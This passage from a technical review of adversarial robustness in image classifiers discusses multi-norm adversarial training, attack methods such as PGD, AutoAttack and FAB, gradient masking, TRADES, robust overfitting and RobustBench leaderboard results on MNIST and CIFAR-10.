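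To test how robust one network can be in several norms at once, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image separately in each norm. Their "max" method trains the network on the attacked image with the highest loss, and their "average" method trains it on all of them. The computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST under the best attacks, with perturbations limited to 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network resists every attack in all three norms.

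| Training | Without attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Average of three | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Max of three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

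Multi-step training works in L2 and L1 when the training attack uses the same norm. On the L2-trained network, PGD was a stronger attack than the Boundary Attack, so there is no sign of gradient masking. However, the L∞-trained network does better against L2 PGD than the L2-trained one (78.1% against 74.7%), so L2 training could have lowered its loss further by learning thresholds that hide the gradient. Its success may therefore have been partly luck, since it reached a solution with a higher loss that was more robust.

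Training on all three norms at once worked less well. The lowest of the three single-norm results in the last column is 71.8%, which one network could match if the norms did not conflict. The best combined network reached 52.4%. Both combined networks learned thresholds that resist L∞ attacks but mask the gradients in L1 and L2. Under L2 attacks, the "max" network had 75.7% accuracy against PGD but 59.7% against the Boundary Attack. Training on a strong multi-step attack does not prevent gradient masking, even in the norms used for training.

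The conflict between L∞ and L1 robustness is milder on CIFAR-10. With limits of 4/255 in L∞ and 2,000/255 in L1, the ordinarily trained network had 0.0% accuracy under attack in both norms. L∞ training gave 71.0% in L∞ and 16.4% in L1, so some robustness carried over to L1. L1 training gave 66.2% in L1 and 53.4% in L∞. The "max" network resisted both attacks on 61.1% of images, about five percentage points below the 66.2% possible without a conflict. Gradient attacks in L1 were much stronger than the Pointwise Attack on all these networks, which suggests that thresholds were not hiding the gradient.

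A network that resists each kind of change separately may still be vulnerable to a mix of them. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that split the total permitted change between two kinds. For an MNIST network trained on both L∞ changes and rotations, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% when the attacker could mix the two. On CIFAR-10, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

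*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) improved on these methods by combining the norms in a single attack. At every step, the attack tries one move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It can therefore begin with a faint change to the whole image and continue with a strong change to a few pixels.

With the same MNIST limits, a network trained this way resisted all attacks on 58.4% of images. Their own versions of "max" and "average" training reached 42.1% and 34.9%. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the combined attack gave 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for "average" training and 34.9% for "max" training. A network trained only in L∞ resisted all three kinds of attack on 15.6% of images.

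The new method was also more reliable. About 40% of its MNIST training runs exceeded 50% accuracy against all three norms, while only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40% accuracy. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% against gradient attacks alone. Most of the difference between methods appeared only when Maini, Wong and Kolter added the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. The networks that failed against this attack had more thresholding filters in their first layer.

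## The published CIFAR-10 network under attack

The thresholds that protect the published MNIST network help little on colour photographs, so CIFAR-10 is a better test of whether multi-step adversarial training works on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 classified 47.0% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD at an L∞ limit of 8/255. By 2020, stronger attacks had lowered this to 44.0%. An undefended network of the same design classifies at most 3.5% correctly under attack.

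### The original results

Mądry and colleagues first reported results for a separate network trained with the same settings as the released one. Every attack in the table can change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Steps | Network used to compute the images | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | The one under attack | 32.7% | 56.1% |
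| PGD | 7 | The one under attack | – | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | The one under attack | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | 30 | The one under attack | – | 46.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | Separately trained copy | – | 67.0% |
| PGD | 7 | Separately trained copy | – | 64.2% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | 30 | Separately trained copy | – | 78.7% |
| FGSM | 1 | Undefended copy | – | 85.6% |
| PGD | 7 | Undefended copy | – | 86.0% |

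Adversarial training raised accuracy by 42 percentage points under 20-step PGD but by only 23 points under FGSM, because FGSM misses many adversarial examples on the undefended network. A weak attack can therefore also make a defence look less useful than it is.

The table covers two of the five signs of gradient masking, and the network shows neither. First, the iterative attacks were stronger than the one-step attack, with 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 56.1% under FGSM. This is weak evidence, since FGSM-trained networks pass the same test. Second, direct attacks were stronger than transferred ones. Seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients and 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy. Checking for the other three signs requires attacks with no perturbation limit, random sampling, and attacks at a range of limits.

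Adversarial images computed on an undefended network lowered the published network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. An evaluation that used only those images would have measured robust accuracy at about 86%, nearly twice the true figure.

Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### The one defence that held up

Athalye and colleagues tested multi-step training and eight other defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They attacked the defences over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using 100 to 10,000 gradient steps as needed. At a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy fell to 0%, 0%, 5% and 9% with four of the other defences, and to 47% with multi-step training.

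Their new attacks got around a particular component of each defence. If a defence rounded or filtered the image, they ran the network normally but computed the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. If a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. If a defence ran a long optimisation on each image, they rewrote the problem in other variables so that the gradient did not have to pass through the optimisation. Multi-step training produces an ordinary residual network, which has no such component.

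Athalye and colleagues concluded that multi-step training does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their reasons were that gradient attacks on the network succeed on some images and that Mądry and colleagues had themselves run all the tests for signs of masking. By "obfuscated gradients" they mean masking that follows from a defence's design, so their conclusion does not cover masking that a network learns in training. The evidence against learned masking therefore comes mostly from the tests, which are not conclusive.

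They also cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness in other norms.

Cascade adversarial training was the only other defence of the nine that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. It trains one network, computes iterative attacks on it, and adds the resulting images to the training data of a second network. To save time, the second network's own training attacks take a single step. The second network kept 15% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.015, about half the usual limit.

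### The challenge

In *cifar10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited attacks on a network whose weights and random seed they initially kept secret, as they had for MNIST. Their own best transfer attack ran PGD on an adversarially trained network they had made public, and reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%. They released the secret weights in December 2017 and opened a leaderboard for direct attacks.

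The table combines leaderboard entries up to August 2018 with later published results on the same network. *Diversity can be Transferred* gives the figures for tuned PGD, MultiTargeted and its own method, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI).

| Year | Attack | Steps × starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FGSM | 1 × 1 | 55.55% |
| 2017 | PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | 20 × 1 | 47.76% |
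| 2017 | PGD | 20 × 1 | 47.04% |
| 2018 | PGD | 20 × 10 | 45.21% |
| 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | – | 44.71% |
| 2019 | Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 44.03% |
| 2020 | PGD with ODI | 20 × 20 | 44.45% |
| 2020 | PGD with ODI, tuned | 150 × 20 | 44.00% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | – | 44.04% |

Better starting points helped more than extra computation. PGD with ODI used 400 gradient steps per image and lowered accuracy slightly more than tuned PGD did with 180,000. ODI lowered accuracy by 1.6 points here, but by only 0.1 on the MNIST network. *Diversity can be Transferred* suggests that this is because the CIFAR-10 network is more non-linear, so random changes to the pixels vary its output less effectively.

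Together, these attacks lowered accuracy by three points from the original 47.04%. This barely changes the comparison with an undefended network, where the original gap was 43.5 points. If the published network's true robust accuracy is 44.0%, the gap is between 40.5 and 44.0 points, since the undefended network's accuracy must be between 0% and 3.5%.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack because researchers often tuned attacks badly when testing their own defences. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every network, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

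The first component is Auto-PGD, or APGD, which changes its step size as it goes. On the published MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Croce and Hein tried PGD with seven fixed step sizes, and the loss soon stopped rising with nearly all of them, even in runs of 1,000 steps. APGD works as follows:

1. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, so that it can explore widely. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one.
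2. At set points it checks its progress. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and later ones follow more closely.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last check.
4. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far and searches more finely around it.

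The second component is APGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that no step size can fix. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and two others 3 and 1, which makes the probability of the correct class 87%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it makes the probabilities of the other classes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so PGD cannot change the image. Croce and Hein had met such a case in earlier work, a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell from 90.2% to 12.9% when they divided all its scores by a million.

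Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, this is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong answer. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong class at a time, covering the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. Targeting strengthened the attack on the published network, leaving 44.28% accuracy compared with 46.03% for the untargeted version.

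The third component, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), searches for the smallest successful change instead of the highest loss within a limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients. Croce and Hein chose such different methods because one or more of them fail badly on some networks, and because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

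The table gives the accuracy that each component left on the two published networks, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Component | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| APGD on DLR, targeted | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On MNIST, the attack without gradients was the strongest, which suggests mild gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 it was the weakest by more than eight points, so the gradients there contain useful information. The three gradient attacks differ in their loss or their goal, but their results are within half a point of each other. All four attacks together succeeded on only 24 more images, out of 10,000, than the best one alone. If many adversarial examples within the limit remained undiscovered, attacks this different would probably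 have found more that the others missed.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. A network can resist it without being robust, as the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence did. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists a later CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94% when the attack used a substitute gradient for part of the network. The published network has no unusual parts that would make such an attack necessary.

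### Attacks that look for the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack looks for the closest adversarial example to each image, without a preset limit on distance. Researchers can use it to estimate how much farther from the images training moved the adversarial examples, which accuracy at 8/255 does not show. One run per image gives robust accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a new run for each ε.

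The Carlini-Wagner attack combines two goals, a wrong answer and a small change to the image, in a weighted sum, but the best weight varies a great deal between images. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST. The attack therefore has to search for the weight again on each image, which can take thousands of steps.

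Their own attack, DDN, handles the two goals separately. At each step it moves the image along the gradient of the loss, then rescales the total change to a chosen L2 length. The new length is slightly shorter if the image from the previous step fooled the network, and slightly longer if it didn't. The attack soon moves back and forth across the boundary between classes, while the gradient steps turn the change towards a direction in which the boundary is closer. DDN found changes about as small as the Carlini-Wagner attack did, in about a hundredth of the steps.

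*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) extended this idea beyond L2 to L0, L1 and L∞. Its attack, FMN, alternates between taking a PGD step within the current limit and adjusting that limit. FMN's changes to the image were smaller than those of earlier attacks in the three added norms and about the same size in L2. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps the two alternating steps and adds a search for the best loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.

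At each step, FAB replaces the network with a linear approximation, as DeepFool does, and finds the nearest boundary between classes in that approximation. It then finds the point on this boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. Including the second point keeps the search from drifting away from the original. When the network misclassifies the image, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

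The two-pixel classifier with a ReLU unit shows why going back helps. It computes 3a − b − 0.5 − 4 · max(0, b − 0.5), and the image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 has a minimal L∞ distance of 0.125. The unit is inactive at the image, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 0.15 away, at a = 0.35 and b = 0.55. The true score there is −0.2, already a wrong answer, and DeepFool would stop with a distance of 0.15. FAB instead goes back to a = 0.365 and b = 0.535, where the unit is active. The slopes at this point put the boundary 0.125 from the original, and the next step reaches it. (The real attack also overshoots slightly at each step, which this example leaves out.)

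The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from the closest real image that the network puts in a different class. It searches the straight line between that image and the original for the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to get as close to the original as possible while staying on the estimated boundary, within the valid pixel range and within a maximum step length. The gradient is more likely to be informative near the boundary than at an image that the network classifies with great confidence.

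No single attack is best on every network. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in August 2018, but on a smaller adversarially trained network at 8/255, it only reduced accuracy to 56.3%, while FAB reduced it to 23.3%. *AttackBench* (2024) therefore tests gradient-based attacks on a range of robust and non-robust networks under the same conditions. It scores each attack by how close its changes are in size to the smallest known changes that fool the network, and also takes into account how many queries the attack needed.

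### How far the distances moved

In the paper that introduced FAB, Croce and Hein compared undefended and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, all with eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. These networks are smaller than the published one. The undefended network classified 89.2% of unmodified images correctly, and the one trained on L∞ PGD examples classified 79.4% correctly. The table gives the smallest mean distance that any attack found, over images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

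| Norm | Undefended | PGD-trained in L∞ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.006 | 0.024 | 4.0 |
| L2 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| L1 | 2.87 | 5.79 | 2.0 |

Because of rounding, the L∞ ratio could be anywhere from 3.6 to 4.5. On the 0-to-255 scale, the mean distance rose from about 1.5 to about 6.

Croce and Hein's accuracies at several perturbation limits allow an estimate of the median distance over all test images. With adversarial training, the median rose from about 1.2/255 to 3.9/255 in L∞, a factor of 3.4, and from about 0.17 to 0.47 in L2, a factor of 2.8. These ratios are lower partly because misclassified images count as having distance 0, and the adversarially trained network misclassified about twice as many as the undefended one.

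Unlike on MNIST, the gain extends to L2. It also depends much less on the choice of attack, as the ratios of mean L2 distances show:

| L2 attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, PGD-trained in L∞ | Ratio, CIFAR-10 | Ratio, published MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.28 | 0.96 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.21 | 0.74 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Linear Region Attack | 0.22 | 0.74 | 3.4 | 1.25 |
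| FAB | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, the apparent gain shrinks from more than fourfold to 12% as the attacks improve, but on CIFAR-10 even DeepFool, which overestimated both distances by about a third, gave nearly the same ratio as FAB. A network trained on L2 examples had a mean L2 distance of 0.70, no better than the L∞-trained network's 0.73. Rony and colleagues, however, found an advantage for L2 training. At an L2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues.

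PGD, however, overstated the robustness of the smaller adversarially trained network. At an L2 limit of 1.25, accuracy was 33.2% under PGD but 11.2% under FAB. Raising the L1 limit from 12.5 to 20 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 33.9% to 32.8%, although another gradient attack left 0.9% at 20. When a larger limit barely helps an attack, that is one sign of gradient masking. The likely cause is the cross-entropy loss, because attacks that compare class scores directly could still use the gradients. The undefended network had the same problem, with about 12% accuracy under PGD at an L1 limit of 10 and 0.7% under the best attack, so adversarial training did not create the problem, though it may have made it worse.

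The published network shows little sign of this in L∞ or L2. Brendel and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images at an L∞ limit of 0.03, and accuracy was 57.1% under PGD and 57.0% under their own attack. Both figures are well above the leaderboard's. The slightly lower limit explains only part of this difference, and Brendel and colleagues may have left out images that the network already misclassified. The median L2 distance was 0.75 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.73 with DDN and 0.72 with their attack. On the published MNIST network, the same three attacks gave 3.24, 1.59 and 1.15.

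Better starting points lowered the L2 distances slightly further. In *Diversity can be Transferred*, the Carlini-Wagner attack with ten restarts found a mean distance of 0.71 on the published CIFAR-10 network, and 0.67 when ODI was used to choose the starting points. The L1 distances are less certain, because the median from Brendel and colleagues' attack was 2.5 times smaller than the median from EAD, an established L1 attack.

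The published network classifies 87.1% of unmodified images correctly and 44.0% under AutoAttack, so the attacks fool it on almost exactly half of the images it would otherwise get right. The median L∞ distance found for those images is therefore roughly 8/255, or 0.031. A similar estimate for the smaller undefended network is 1.3/255, but the networks differ too much in design for the ratio of the two estimates to measure the effect of training.

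These distances and the 44.0% are all upper bounds, so the ratios are only estimates. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances for much smaller CIFAR-10 networks. For their PGD-trained networks, a combination of attacks overestimated the mean L∞ distance by less than 5%, though the perturbations used in training were limited to only 2/255. A new attack would cancel the fourfold L∞ gain on Croce and Hein's networks only if it found adversarial examples about four times closer on the trained network and none closer on the undefended one.

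## Which later gains on CIFAR-10 survived stronger attacks

After 2017, many papers reported CIFAR-10 networks that were far more robust than the one Mądry and colleagues had published. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test over 50 networks, most of them for CIFAR-10, from 35 papers. Some variants of adversarial training kept their full advantage over the Mądry network. Others had claimed a larger advantage but turned out to be less robust than the Mądry network.

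### The 2020 re-test

Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 networks without built-in randomness were less accurate than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows nine CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES, which is almost the same).

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Claimed under attack | Re-tested | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
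| Original PGD training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Penalty on non-linear loss | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | −0.03 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% | 2.48 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
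| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |

Of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein list at these limits, 18 lost less than 6 points, with a median loss of 3, and the other 10 lost more than 11. Among the 18, the losses hardly affected comparisons with the original network, which also lost 3 points. The network trained with extra unlabelled images led the original by 15.5 points in both the claimed and re-tested results, and the lead for TRADES fell only from 9.4 to 9.0.

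The last four methods in the table had a different problem. The network trained with adversarial interpolation kept 71.4% accuracy under the AutoAttack component that maximises cross-entropy, but 37.5% under the one that compares class scores. Both attacks follow gradients within the same limit, so most of the apparent robustness depended on which loss the attack maximised. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 66.9% accuracy, so it would have revealed little of this problem. On the TRADES network, accuracy under the two gradient attacks differed by only about 2 points.

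Networks with built-in randomness did even worse. Croce and Hein re-tested nine of these results, and seven fell by more than 10 points, including that of one adversarially trained network, which fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

### The TRADES loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which became a standard starting point for later work. The paper splits a network's error under attack into the natural error, which is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error, which is the share it gets right but for which an adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit. For the published network of Mądry and colleagues, the AutoAttack result implies a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%.

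TRADES has one term for each part:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ CE(f(x), y) + β · maximum over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities f(x + δ) differ from f(x) and is zero when they are the same. The constant β weights the second term.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.6 on the attacked version. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. A network that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image would have a loss of 0.69 with any β. So the more accurate network has the lower loss only when β is small.

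Only the first term uses the correct label. PGD training compares the output on the attacked image with the label, while TRADES compares it with the output on the original image. The attack used in TRADES training is designed to increase the difference between these two outputs.

### When TRADES masks gradients

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this loss sometimes produces gradient masking. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes. Two runs with the same settings (β = 3, 256 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.1) but different random seeds gave these results at 8/255:

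| Run | Without attack | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The network with higher accuracy under PGD had half the robust accuracy of the other. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, exposed the problem by lowering the first network's accuracy more than 16 points further than PGD did.

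Li and colleagues called a run unstable if Square Attack lowered accuracy by at least 8 points more than PGD did. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size tested. With β = 3, all ten were unstable with 128 images per batch, seven with 256 and none with 512. With β = 6, only one of 30 runs was unstable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also prevented instability with β = 3, but not with β = 1.

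CIFAR-10 was much less affected. One of six runs was unstable with β = 1, and none of the six runs at each of β = 3 and β = 6 was. Six runs are too few to rule out instability at those two settings, where the true rate could still be as high as 39%. But the published TRADES network shows no sign of it, since its accuracy under Square Attack was 59.4%, 6 points higher than under the best gradient attack.

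To follow the masking during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attack that ends at the image x′, it is

FOSC = maximum over δ in S of ⟨x + δ − x′, ∇L(x′)⟩,

the amount by which the loss could still rise within the limit if the slopes at x′ held everywhere. Take the first two-pixel classifier, with the score 3a − b − 0.5 and a limit of 0.2, and treat the negative of the score as the loss. An attack that has lowered a by 0.2 but raised b by only 0.1 has an FOSC of 0.1, because raising b by another 0.1 would lower the score by that much. Once b has also reached its limit, the FOSC is zero.

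In unstable runs, the FOSC jumped while accuracy under PGD barely changed, and plots of the loss around an image became jagged. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images better than the originals, as FGSM-trained networks do. Li and colleagues examined one run batch by batch and found that when the instability began, the gradient of the KL term rose sharply while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. This suggests that the instability comes from the KL term, which compares the two outputs.

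Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update, which briefly lowered accuracy on unmodified images. Li and colleagues based their repair on this. They measure the FOSC after each epoch, and if it exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a network from an epoch with a high FOSC. On the seeds that had been unstable, these changes raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in stable runs (20.1%).

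The FOSC cannot detect every kind of masking. For a staircase function, like the rounding step in the first section, the computed slopes are all zero, so the FOSC is also zero and the attack appears to have converged.

### Robust overfitting

TRADES kept a 9-point lead over the original network under AutoAttack, but its loss function may not be the main reason. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robustness throughout training. Accuracy on test images attacked with ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the network had kept improving on attacked training images, a pattern the researchers called robust overfitting.

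This loss of robustness is real rather than an artefact of the attack, because the attack stays the same and the gap is between training images and unseen images. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too.

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that classified them most accurately under attack. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% test accuracy under attack, almost matching the highest value reached during training (53.3%).

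The TRADES result had also relied on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, accuracy under PGD fell to 49.4%, compared with the 56.6% reported in its paper. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on a network of the same design under the same kind of attack. The two methods also scored similarly under AutoAttack, with 53.42% for the network Rice and colleagues released and 53.08% for TRADES, although the first network was twice as wide. The gain from TRADES therefore survived stronger attacks, but much of it probably came from stopping training early. The network that Mądry and colleagues published may have scored several points below what their method could achieve.

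Penalising large weights, cutting patches out of training images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues found that adding photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier did help, and with early stopping the smaller network reached 59.8%.

### More images, larger networks and averaged weights

The RobustBench leaderboard includes pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differ mainly in one respect. In the table, WRN-28-10 stands for a wide residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width. The figures are each network's lowest known accuracy at 8/255.

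| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images, WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16, no extra images | 56.82% | 57.14% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, with extra images | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, with 100 million generated images | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 100 million generated images to 20 million from a better generator, WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 67.31% |
| Weight averaging, modified WRN-34 | 61.56% | 62.54% |

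More images made the largest difference, which fits with robust overfitting and with the theoretical results of Schmidt and colleagues on how much data robust learning needs. A larger network gained about 3 points when it had plenty of images, but almost nothing without them. (The jump from WRN-34-20 is also a smaller one.)

A generative model that imitates CIFAR-10 can supply as many images as needed in place of photographs. The quality of the images matters as well as their number. The two networks in the fifth row come from different papers, so the better generator may not explain the whole 3.9-point difference.

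Weight averaging added 1 point here, compared with 6 in Pan's experiments on multi-step training. Pan's networks were trained without generated images, so they may have had more robust overfitting for averaging to correct.

### The 2024 scaling study

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined these ingredients and asked how far they could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, one of the formulas they fitted to the results reduces to

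loss = A / Nᵖ + B / D^q + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, p and q are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images.

With good images, the most efficient way to use more computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate. By this rule, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. The largest network in the study, a WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. It used the TRADES loss with β = 5, ten-step training attacks, weight averaging and 300 million different generated images.

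The formulas also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Even matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, more than a hundred million times what the largest network needed. This estimate extrapolates very far and applies only to the training methods and network designs of the time.

A small human study suggested a reason for the ceiling. The WRN-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged from their answers that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some looked like a different class. Such images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the attack changed them enough to affect the correct label. Without them, the network's accuracy under attack would be 79.5%. The number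 of invalid images is uncertain, because there were only four raters and three of them knew the study's purpose. But an L∞ limit of 8/255 is evidently too large for some CIFAR-10 images, so 100% accuracy under attack is not a realistic target.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The WRN-94-16 was still in first place in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026), published in July, counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at this limit, none of them newer than 2024. These are the top five, with the published network of Mądry and colleagues and an undefended one for comparison:

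| Rank | Network | Year | Without attack | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16, 300 million generated images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8, 300 million generated images | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Modified WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
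| 5 | WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 79 | Published network, PGD training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Undefended WRN-28-10 | – | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The current leader is almost 30 points more accurate than the published network under AutoAttack. It is also 6.5 points more accurate on unmodified images, where it is only about 1 point less accurate than the undefended network.

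### How far to trust an AutoAttack result

AutoAttack can overstate robustness, as it did for MeanSparse, the second entry in the table. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already been trained. Under AutoAttack it appeared to improve the leading network by 1.6 points, but an attack with a substitute gradient for the new operation left the modified network 0.6 points behind the original. The error was larger for a network with an added block based on differential equations. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, nearly 5 points higher than without the block, but adversarial images transferred from the unmodified network lowered it to 64.20%, 2.4 points lower than without the block.

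AutoAttack seems much more reliable on ordinary networks. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points on the 11 entries for which RobustBench reports that test. Two networks with proven bounds allow a stricter check. One CIFAR-10 network has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.4% of images. For an MNIST network at 0.3, the figures are 93.96% and 93.32%. However, both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, and may be easier to attack accurately than the leading networks.

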